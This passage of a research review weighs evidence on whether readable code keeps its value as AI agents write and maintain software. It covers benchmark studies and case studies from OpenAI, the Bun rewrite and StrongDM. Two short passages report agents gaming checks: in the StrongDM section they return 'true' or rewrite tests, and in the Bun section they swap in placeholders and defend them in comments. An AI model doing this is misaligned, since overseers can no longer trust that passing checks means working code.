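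More recent research on agents is less reassuring. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) summarises a study by Balepur and colleagues (2026), in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. When participants later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their initial advantage. If the same people did both tasks, as the summary suggests, their difficulty may have had little to do with how the agent wrote, because people usually understand code better if they wrote it themselves. The participants in *Echoes of AI* were all new to the code they extended, so that experiment couldn't detect this kind of loss.

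Someone who wrote a program can remember what its badly named variables stand for, but anyone else has to work it out. Nobody remembers writing an agent's code, so repairs could be more expensive even if the code is as clear as a person's. Readability would then be worth more per repair.

Studies of real projects also suggest that agents write code differently from the older assistants. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that autonomous agents consistently made code more complex and increased warnings from automatic checks. They sped up development only in projects that had not used AI tools before. In an experiment with AI maintainers instead of people, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that agents, too, did worse when building on agent-written code.

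*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents and 4,027 from people in the same projects, and followed the accepted changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the human developers. A buyer might therefore get more maintainable code by switching agents, perhaps at no extra cost. If so, many buyers could prefer readable code without prices reflecting it.

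People still do most of the work on AI-generated code after it enters a project. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* looked at about 3,200 changes to more than 1,000 files in 100 popular projects and found that human developers made the large majority of the changes to AI-generated files. Changes to these files most often added features, whereas changes to human-written files were mostly bug fixes.

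The study also found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. This could mean that the AI-generated files needed less work, that they did less important jobs, or that developers preferred to leave them alone. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations, because projects choose which work to give to agents.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

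In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked whether the maintainers who run software projects would accept AI-written code that passes automated tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with tests to check each solution. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (small changes to existing code) for 95 of the problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

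The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their own earlier decisions, about what is good enough. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

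Not all of these rejections were about readability. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests missed it. Others worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which METR classed as poor code quality. That category is the closest to illegibility, although a patch can break a convention and still be easy to follow. METR found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

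METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. The problems were also small (the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average), and the maintainers had to review the patches without their usual automatic checks. METR found some sign that the gap was growing over time, but the trend was much weaker among models that were the best available when released. Models released since the study may do better.

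METR notes that open-source projects may also judge code differently once agents write and review more of it. If markets reward readability only while people must repair the output, maintainers who no longer edit code by hand would still reject patches that don't work, but would stop rejecting patches for being wordy or unconventional. METR could test this by repeating the study with projects where agents do almost all the maintenance and comparing the reasons for rejection.

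Even that would measure standards rather than willingness to pay. The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, so they gave up nothing by rejecting an untidy patch. A company that had to pay for a tidier version might accept the untidy one, especially at a discount. A more direct experiment would offer companies a readable and a less readable version of the same working program at different prices, with the seller promising to do all repairs and extensions for free. If companies still paid more for the readable version, they must want it for some reason other than repair.

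## Experiments with AI agents that maintain code

In the economic model, even when people repaired nothing, a company still paid for some legibility if its agents cost less to run on legible code. Researchers have begun to measure how much tidy code helps agents and which of its features they need.

### Clean and messy versions of the same software

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) compared how one agent worked on clean and messy versions of the same software. They counted code as cleaner if SonarQube, a tool that scans code for violations of style and structure rules, reported fewer violations. Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube and so has an interest in the result.

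Trivedi and Schmitt made pairs of project versions that differed only in cleanliness, because real projects don't come in such pairs. AI agents degraded three clean SonarSource repositories (a repository holds all of a project's code) by copying logic into several places, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. Agents also cleaned up three open-source repositories that had many violations. The software had to keep passing its tests, so both versions should behave the same way. In one pair, the clean version had 94 violations and the messy one had 2,825.

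They then prepared 33 tasks, most of them in parts of the code where the two versions differed most. The instructions described what the software should do without naming any file or function, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself. Hidden tests checked the software's external behavior. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials.

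The agent's work passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, which is practically no difference. On clean code, however, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens. It also went back 34% less often to files it had already edited, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as a sign that it was less uncertain about its earlier edits.

The results behind these averages varied widely. Excluding six control tasks, the effect of clean code on input tokens ranged from a 47% reduction to a 44% increase, and clean code reduced token use in only 16 of 27 tasks. Even when the agent repeated the same task on the same code ten times, the highest token count was typically about two and a half times the lowest. Averaging over hundreds of trials removes much of this noise, but the study covers only six repositories and one agent, so the reduction could easily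 be larger or smaller with other repositories or agents.

Most of the saving came from tasks that required changes in several parts of a program, where the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on clean code. When the work centred on one very complicated function or class, it used 1.8% more. In a task from BCEL, an open-source Java library, the messy version had two functions of several hundred lines each, and the clean-up had split each of them into about ten smaller functions with descriptive names. The agent could search for the right name instead of reading the whole function, and it used 35% fewer input tokens even though the files were no smaller. In a task from another project, Genie, the clean-up had added small functions around the main one but left the main one unchanged. The agent had more code to look through and used 8% more input tokens.

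### What the saving is worth

A typical task in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark takes about 4 million tokens, according to research that Trivedi and Schmitt cite. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that task costs $8, and a saving of 7–8% is worth about $0.60. The real saving is probably smaller, because an agent sends most of the same text again at every step, and providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed and cached. If nine tenths of the tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the saving is about $0.11.

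A company also has to pay for the clean-up. If it used as many tokens as ten ordinary tasks, it would pay for itself after about 130 more tasks in the same code. A large team might complete that many in a few weeks, but a small internal tool might never reach that number.

The economic model assumed a larger saving, with one unit of legibility costing $100 and halving the $300 that agents spent on upkeep. A 7–8% saving on $300 is only $21 to $24. The comparison is inexact because no one knows how many units of legibility separate the clean and messy repositories. But in most pairs the clean versions had roughly a fifth or less of the messy versions' violations, and a company that saved only 7–8% from such a large change would have little reason to pay $100 for it.

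Fewer failures could be worth much more than fewer tokens, but the experiment wasn't very sensitive to a drop in failures. The agent passed more than 90% of the hidden tests on messy code, which left little room for improvement on clean code. Trivedi and Schmitt also didn't check whether the agent broke anything that the repositories' existing tests covered.

### Building on an agent's code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* used harder tasks and did find a difference in success. Its method, CodeThread, tests whether an agent does worse when it starts from code that another agent wrote. The researchers take an issue from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. They delete the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and ask an agent to write the missing code.

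The researchers keep the agent's version of the code only if it passes the tests for the old behaviour and still fails the tests for the issue. This ensures that the agent has restored what the functions did without also resolving the issue. An agent then tries to resolve the issue twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the agent-written version. The task and tests are the same both times, so any systematic difference in success should come from the starting code.

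*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* applied the method to 1,377 problems from four benchmarks, with four models. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent succeeded less often when it started from agent-written code. The largest drop in success rate was 13.1 percentage points, from 45.2% to 32.0%, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. If every attempt had the same chance of success and the company could recognise a successful one, it would need 3.1 attempts per solved problem instead of 2.2. This would increase its cost by 40%, far more than Trivedi and Schmitt's 7–8%.

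But this was the worst case. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). Some individual results are also based on very few problems. For example, GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on one benchmark was a difference of two problems out of 16.

Better scores on standard measures of maintainability would not necessarily have prevented these failures. The researchers analysed 405 cases in which the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, which was the human code in 65% of them. They compared the two versions of the starting code on four common measures, including the number of possible paths through a function and how deeply its conditions are nested. None of the four predicted which version would lead to success.

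A better predictor was whether the first agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version silently fills in a default. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. But the statistical analysis as a whole explained only a small part of the pattern, and an AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to these changes.

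The drop may partly reflect how the benchmarks work. Developers wrote the tests with the human code in mind, so a version that handles errors differently but sensibly could fail them. The models may also have seen the human code, and even its later fix, during training. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, one of the four benchmarks, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. It had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that some tests reject correct solutions. Faulty tests affect both versions and may mostly add noise, but having seen the human code in training would give models an advantage on that version.

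The models are also fairly old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in September 2025, and newer models may adapt more easily to another agent's code.

### Stronger models and unhealthy code

More capable models seem to depend less on good structure. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked six models to refactor short Python programs, then tested whether the programs still worked. They also tried Claude Code, running the strongest of the six. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score that the study used to measure quality. The score runs from 1 to 10, and the researchers called programs healthy if they scored at least 9.

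| Model or agent | Healthy programs it broke | Unhealthy programs it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 54% | 63% |
| Gemma | 44% | 59% |
| GLM | 40% | 50% |
| gpt-oss | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen | 19% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 4% | 5% |

The medium-sized models in the first five rows broke healthy programs significantly less often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, the differences were small and could have been due to chance. These two worked on 1,000 programs instead of 5,000, so the experiment might have missed a modest benefit. Claude Code also made the most cautious changes, often just renaming variables and tidying the layout, which is less risky than restructuring the program.

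If this pattern holds, AI agents could need well-structured code less as models improve, at the same time as people need it less for repairs. Good structure would matter most to companies that use small, cheap models for routine maintenance.

The evidence is limited, however, because the programs were contest solutions of 60 to 120 lines, with the comments removed. An agent that can handle a messy program of that size may still fail on a messy codebase of a million lines. Borg and colleagues also tried to use CodeHealth, program length and a measure of the model's uncertainty to predict which refactorings by the medium-sized models would fail. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three, but the predictions were only slightly better than chance.

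### Agents that extend their own code

Small flaws might do more damage if an agent keeps building on them. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent gets a new description and its earlier code, but no record of its conversations. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. It later has to add other languages, searches based on the structure of code, and automatic fixes. If it designed the first version around Python alone, it will have to redo much of that work.

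No agent got through all the stages of any problem. The best, running GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of stages. Orlanski and colleagues also found that the code tended to get worse. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs. Erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex, rose in 77%. In one run, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages because the agent kept adding a nearly identical branch for each new option.

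On average, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. Those projects range from hobby programs to major frameworks, so they are an imperfect comparison for programs an agent has just written. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but more slowly than in the agents' code.

The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem. It would probably have risen even if the code had been clean, because the programs got bigger and the later requirements may have been harder.

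In a second, more informative experiment, Orlanski and colleagues told three OpenAI models to avoid wordy and over-engineered code. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's erosion score fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But its average cost per stage rose from $1.51 to $1.68, which suggests that cleaner code did not quickly pay for itself through savings at later stages. The share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. On average, the instructions to avoid bad code or to plan first raised costs by 12.1%.

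Each problem had only three to eight stages, so savings might still appear over a longer period. But the instructions mostly made the code cleaner at the start and didn't stop it from getting worse afterwards. A company that wanted to keep its codebase clean would probably also have to pay for regular clean-ups.

### Names, comments and layout

Dividing a program into sensible parts can help an agent navigate the code, as it did in BCEL. Other features of readable code exist mainly for people. Descriptive names and comments don't affect how a program runs, and in most languages neither does indentation. If agents had no use for these features, they could keep a codebase well structured but very hard for people to read.

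Names help language models understand code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in programs without changing what the programs did. GPT-4o recognised one program as Minesweeper when it had its original names, but without them the model only described, line by line, how numbers in a grid changed. GPT-4o's average score for summarising programs of this kind fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. The effect was much smaller for contest solutions, where the original names are often single letters and the structure of the algorithm reveals its purpose.

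Renaming usually also made the models worse at predicting a program's output, though this task shouldn't require meaningful names. When Le and colleagues used placeholders such as "var1", GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of programs fell from 76.6% to 70.2%. One reason seems to be that familiar names helped the model recall answers it had already seen. When the researchers changed the inputs to the contest programs but kept the original names, GPT-4o gave the correct answer for the old input in 13 cases. It did so in five cases with visually confusing names and in two with misleading names.

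New private software isn't in a model's training data, so its names can't prompt this kind of recall. Today's agents can also run a program instead of predicting its output, and they can look for its purpose in tests or documentation. So bad names would probably hurt them less than they hurt the models of 2024 and early 2025. But an agent that already knows what its code is for can choose good names with very little effort, so even a small benefit could be enough to preserve them.

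The evidence on comments is mixed. Trivedi and Schmitt describe a study by Simoes and Venson (2025) in which nine models rated the readability of twelve Java classes (units of code that group related functions and data). Renaming changed the ratings most, removing comments changed them less, and fixing the issues SonarQube flagged made almost no difference. The study measured only the models' ratings, and a model may work well with code it rates badly.

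Trivedi and Schmitt also tested the effect of comments in four of their six pairs, by removing redundant ones and making the rest similar in the two versions. In one pair, the clean version started with about 8,000 more lines of comments. Before the change, the agent used 1.2% more input tokens on the clean version than on the other, and afterwards it used 18% fewer. Part of the saving came from the clean files becoming shorter, but they estimate that it would still be at least 13% after accounting for length. Comments that only repeat the code seem to make an agent use more tokens, but a comment that warns about a connection to a distant file could still save it a long search.

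Layout is the clearest case of a code feature that helps only people. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary indentation, spaces and line breaks from code in four programming languages, then asked ten models to fill in missing sections. This cut input tokens by 24.5% on average, and the models did about as well as they did with the original formatting. DeepSeek V3, for example, solved 80.0% of the problems without the formatting and 79.1% with it.

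But a company can have this saving without giving people unreadable code. Pan and colleagues built a tool that removes the layout before a model reads the code and restores it for human readers, which takes an average of 76 milliseconds. Readable layout therefore costs almost nothing, and people could keep it even if machines did nearly all the maintenance. A formatting tool can't restore names this way, because it can't determine what a variable called "x7" originally stood for.

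Telling models to write code without layout is riskier. GPT-4o did this well in three of the languages, but Gemini 1.5 often removed spaces or line breaks that the language requires, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

### Code conventions for agents

Some programmers want to redesign code conventions around agents. In *Beyond Human-Readable*, Ustynov (2026) proposes that code should keep text that carries meaning and drop text that doesn't. Names would stay descriptive, and the notes explaining each change would get longer. Boilerplate, which a framework requires but which does little of a program's real work, would be removed as far as possible. In Ustynov's example, a Java web feature takes about 170 lines across at least eight files, but only about 18 of those lines contain the business logic.

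Ustynov also suggests using fewer, larger files, because an agent uses a step and some tokens each time it opens a file. An agent new to the project would start with a "program skeleton", a file that lists the main functions, what each one does and where to find it.

In the paper's experiment, Ustynov wrote a log of 200 software events in four formats and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 five questions about each version. Abbreviating the log made the file 17% smaller, but the session used 67% more tokens, apparently because the model used so many to work out the abbreviations. It answered every question correctly in all four formats. This is some evidence that the most compact text isn't the one a model can process with the fewest tokens. But Ustynov ran only one session per format, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

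The proposals about code structure remain untested. Trivedi and Schmitt's results slightly support keeping related code together, since splitting up complicated functions didn't save tokens on average. But language models can overlook information in the middle of a long text, which Ustynov acknowledges as a problem for large files.

A study from ETH Zurich, cited by Ustynov, also gives reason to doubt that a skeleton would save much. It looked at context files, which tell an agent about a project before it starts work. Files written by a model lowered success rates by about 3%, while files that people had curated raised them by about 4%, and both kinds increased token use by more than 20%. A skeleton has different contents, but reading it could likewise use more tokens than it saves.

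Most of these conventions, with the main exception of very large files, would help human readers too. A program skeleton is close to the design document that antirez wants, and good names and fuller notes would make it easier for a person to return to the code after a year. So when a company organises a repository mainly for agents, as OpenAI has done with one of its own, the code need not become unreadable to people. But Ustynov warns that conventions which suit agents can shift work onto human reviewers. If nobody reviewed the code, a company would have no reason to consider that extra work.

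### Whether competition will produce good code

Soohoon Choi (2026) is more confident that market forces will keep code simple. *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future* argues that good code is cheaper because an agent reads less to understand it and writes less to change it. Choi also argues that AI companies will have to offer models that write good code as they compete to help developers ship reliable software quickly. Choi wrote this for Greptile, a company that sells AI code review.

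If Choi is right, code would stay fairly tidy even after people stopped repairing it. Buyers would be paying for cheaper machine work rather than readability, but people would still get much of the benefit of readable code.

The 7–8% saving in tokens gives the argument some support, but Choi expects a much larger effect, with the cost of complex code growing exponentially as codebases grow, which no experiment has shown. Results from SlopCodeBench also suggest that good code costs more to write, at least at first. This is a particular problem when one company writes the software and another maintains it, because the writer bears the extra cost and has to persuade the buyer to pay for later savings.

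Buyers may not ask for good code either. After the user dakshgupta posted *Slop is not necessarily the future* on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter claimed that nobody has ever bought a product because its code was good. Others replied that customers do notice bugs and slow updates, even if they don't know that bad code is the cause. These are anonymous opinions, but they are compatible. Customers would reward reliable software, and a company would invest in clean code only if that were the cheapest way to make its software reliable. If agents could keep a messy program working at low cost, customers would have no reason to complain.

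Another commenter pointed out that even under strong economic pressure to produce maintainable code, AI companies might not know how to train their models to write it. Panickssery makes a similar point, that maintainability is much harder to score than whether code passes its tests. CodeThread makes the problem look even harder, because the usual measures of maintainability didn't predict which code the next agent could build on.

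But the pressure may grow as companies have more code to maintain. Greptile reports that lines of code per developer rose from 6,032 to 20,972 between June 2025 and June 2026. A saving of a few percent is worth more on a larger bill, and a company that expects to keep its software for ten years has a reason to care about it.

The companies that sell the models have less reason to care about tidy code. They mostly charge by the token, as Choi notes, so messy code can bring them more revenue, much as repairs did for the seller in the economic model. Customers could switch to a model that writes tidier code, but they will find it hard to notice that a rival's code would be 7% cheaper to maintain when their agent can use two and a half times as many tokens on one run as on another.

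## What software teams do when agents write and fix the code

At companies where agents write most of the code, engineers now read a smaller share of it. Some teams still expect a person to look at most changes, and at least one team forbids it. If engineers read less because the code now rarely needs human repair, that would support the claim that readability is worth paying for only while people must repair the code. But they may also read less because agents write code faster than anyone can read it, or because they have found easier ways to check it.

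### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged (added to the codebase) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

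By then, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Pull requests that received | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Approximate number, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4 times as many |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% | 1.7 times as many |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 14 times as many |

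The last column is only a rough estimate, because it combines the change in each share with the growth in pull requests. It suggests that people reviewed many more pull requests than before, though a smaller share of the total. Much of the extra review was probably superficial, because the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment.

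He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests received no less human review than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They should have received less if reviewers had skipped AI-written code because they trusted it. After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

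*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in repositories from 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI received a formal review from someone other than the author, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a small number of very productive contributors probably explain most of it. Among "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already reviewed less often than other developers' work before they had agents.

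Reviewers in these organisations also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull requests, including those written without AI. A shortage of time can explain the drop in comments on human-written code more easily than greater trust in AI can.

Code gets even less review in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some maintainers may have read the code and accepted it without commenting, so the share that nobody else read could be lower.

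### Choosing what to read

Addy Osmani, who helps build Anthropic's coding agent, used to advise people to review every line of generated code. He withdraws that advice in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026). He still thinks every change needs some review and someone accountable for releasing it, but that person may not have to read every line. He expects teams to stop reading code sooner where unread code is easier to check and the failures that checks miss are easier to undo. On this view, a team could stop reading changes to a website's layout long before it stopped reading changes to its payment system, because it can easily restore an old layout but may not get lost money back.

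Osmani reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that nobody reads that much code carefully. An automated reviewer checks nearly every pull request, and a person then decides how closely to look before approving it. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the automated findings as wrong. Anthropic estimated that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Osmani says most of those bugs had got past careful human reviewers, so reading wasn't reliable protection either. Anthropic sells this kind of tool, and Osmani acknowledges that he isn't neutral.

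Reading code also helps teams in ways other than finding defects. Osmani cites a 2013 study in which Microsoft developers named finding defects as their main reason for code review, but only 14% of the 570 comments classified were about defects. The others suggested better approaches, shared context, taught colleagues or maintained the team's norms. These benefits would remain even if the code never needed repair. But the company that He and colleagues studied let the share of pull requests with human comments fall by almost half, so it either didn't notice the loss or didn't think preventing it was worth hiring more reviewers.

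Willison (2026) has also become more relaxed about reading. In March he told programmers not to submit pull requests containing code they hadn't reviewed themselves. In August he wrote that using agents well requires confident verification, which sometimes means reviewing every line but can be achieved in other ways. He added that looking over every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change. This is compatible with his March advice, which was about not leaving colleagues to do your checking. His reason in August was that other checks work, and he didn't claim that agents had stopped making mistakes.

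In *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*, the developer Julien Danjou says he hasn't read a full set of changes line by line in weeks. He has several agents review each pull request for different problems, such as security holes and missing error handling. Because the agents share a base model, he expects them to share blind spots, so he also relies on automatic checks that he wrote and read himself. So readable checks matter more to him than readable code.

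### OpenAI's experiment with optional review

A small team at OpenAI made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product the team started in August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule against writing code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. After five months, the repository held about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. Lopopolo estimates that building it took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

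An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change, reviews it and asks other agents for further reviews. It keeps revising the change until those agents approve it, and it often merges the change itself. A person may read the pull request but doesn't have to. As the agents produced more, human testing became the bottleneck, so the team gave Codex ways to test the product. Codex can start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and search its logs. When someone reports a bug, Codex can record one video of the failure and another of the application working after the fix.

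Lopopolo writes that the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility". The team first tried giving Codex one long instruction manual, but it crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. Now a file of about 100 lines lists where to find design documents, plans and known problems, and another agent regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches the code. Every part of the program has the same fixed layers, and automatic checks reject code that connects them in the wrong direction. Other checks limit file length and enforce naming conventions. In some cases, the team had Codex rewrite part of a public library because that took less work than working around code the agent couldn't inspect.

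Lopopolo accepts code that doesn't match human stylistic preferences if it is correct, maintainable and legible to future agents. The team keeps the repository tidy because agents need it tidy, so the tidiness isn't evidence of demand for human readability.

The project needed a lot of human repair at first. Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up "AI slop". They couldn't keep up, so they wrote down rules for good code, such as using shared tools instead of writing new ones each time. Codex now checks the code for violations on a schedule and proposes small corrections. A person can review most of these in under a minute, after which they merge automatically.

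Reading all the code would have been time-consuming but possible. A million lines spread over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so each engineer would have had to read roughly 2,300 lines a day. Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review* gives 30 minutes for 500 lines as an example of thorough review. At that speed, each engineer would have spent about two hours and 20 minutes a day reading, compared with the roughly hour and a half a day that the Friday clean-ups took, averaged over the week. The true figure would be higher, because engineers would also have had to read code that later changes replaced.

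Lopopolo doesn't say whether the team made review optional before or after it automated the clean-ups, so the case doesn't show that less repair led to less reading. He justifies the light checks before merging differently, arguing that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. He also warns that the approach depends on this repository's tools, and that nobody knows how well the program's structure will hold up over several years. OpenAI sells Codex, and the post gives no figures for bugs or incidents.

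### The translation of Bun

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The old code kept producing memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler would have caught. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and added about a million lines. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

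At the busiest stages, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote a piece of code, two others reviewed it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One piece of code had compiled without errors and looked plausible, but a reviewer found that the program freed a block of memory while another component was still using it, and would later try to free it again.

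The other main safeguard was Bun's test suite, which has a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite, and most software has no comparable tests.

Sumner read the planning documents and watched the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, he asked agents to make the program compile, and they replaced difficult functions with placeholders and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

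At Thoughtworks' example speed, reading a million lines once would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of work for one person. At $165 an hour, this would cost $165,000, about as much as the tokens for the whole translation at Anthropic's public prices (Willison, 2026). The delay would probably have been a bigger problem than the expense.

The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June. Three weeks later, Sumner wrote that it started faster on Linux but that otherwise hardly anyone had noticed the change. This is encouraging, but some faults in a program of this size could take much longer to appear.

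Nobody read the whole translation before the merge, but Sumner wanted it to stay readable. He had the agents keep the Rust code close to the original Zig, partly so that the team could still maintain it. The team postponed rewriting the code in a more natural Rust style and removing sections that bypass the compiler's memory checks, so it temporarily gave up some of Rust's advantages in exchange for code its engineers would recognise. This fits the claim well, since the engineers expected to work on the code later. But Sumner also thought a close translation was the least risky way to preserve Bun's behaviour, so he might have chosen it even if no person would ever maintain the result.

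### StrongDM's ban on human review

In July 2025, the software company StrongDM set up a team whose two rules are that humans must not write code and must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that this team builds security infrastructure, where one might expect people to be especially careful.

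The agents soon found ways to cheat on tests. A function that always returns "true" can pass a narrow test, and an agent can rewrite a test stored with the code. The team now describes what users should be able to do in "scenarios", which it often keeps outside the codebase. It then estimates what fraction of the software's attempts at these scenarios would satisfy a user, often using an AI model as the judge. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without overloading the real ones. McCarthy says engineers could always have built such copies, but doing so never made economic sense before agents.

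McCarthy comes closer than Lopopolo or Sumner to saying that people can stop reading code because it needs less repair. He writes that from October 2024, with a new version of Claude 3.5, agents on long projects began to accumulate correct work instead of errors. But he gives no failure rates, and Orlanski and colleagues found that much newer agents still tended to make their code worse as they extended it. StrongDM's results may be due more to better checks than to better code, because McCarthy says the team made little progress until it added tests.

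These checks are expensive. StrongDM's McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer, or about $21,000 a month. The company in He and colleagues' study spent an average of $856 a month on Claude Code in April 2026. StrongDM's figure covers writing the code as well as checking it, but it suggests that a team may need to spend heavily on machine work to do without human readers.

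### How much repair the code still needs

None of these three teams has published figures on how often a person had to step in. Studies of ordinary projects suggest that people still do so regularly. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* reports that people made 1,284 changes to 508 AI-generated files over six months or more, an average of 2.5 per file. There were 36 bug fixes per 100 AI-generated files, compared with 56 per 100 human-written ones.

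The AI-generated files needed fewer fixes, but people still had to work on them often. The difference was largest in the first month, when developers changed the AI-generated files about half as often as the human-written ones, and it narrowed from the fourth month. The study identified agents by their account names, so some of the "human" changes may be the work of people using AI tools. The files also date from before August 2025, and newer agents may write better code and do more of the maintenance.

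In more recent data, he and his colleagues found no sign that AI-written code suddenly made the company's software worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. However, they estimate that AI use increased each developer's bug-fix pull requests by 2.6 times and all pull requests by 1.8 times. They couldn't tell whether the bug fixes were for new AI-written code or older faults. Agents probably wrote most of the fixes, so human repair work may have grown much less than the number of fixes.

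A survey by New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools, had less encouraging results. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that a large majority of organisations had at least one failure in live software linked to AI-written code in the previous six months. Engineers who keep systems running said they lost up to a third of their week to sorting out and restructuring AI-written code. Most teams also said they often release such code without checking it line by line.

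In the same survey, technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own people's code in review. The code can be tidy and still fail under heavy use or in unusual situations, and a reviewer may not spot this however readable the code is. If so, readability would help mainly with later repairs. But New Relic benefits if companies conclude that they need more monitoring. The survey also found nearly twice as many critical problems in AI-written code as in human code that colleagues had reviewed, but some of that difference may come from a lack of review.

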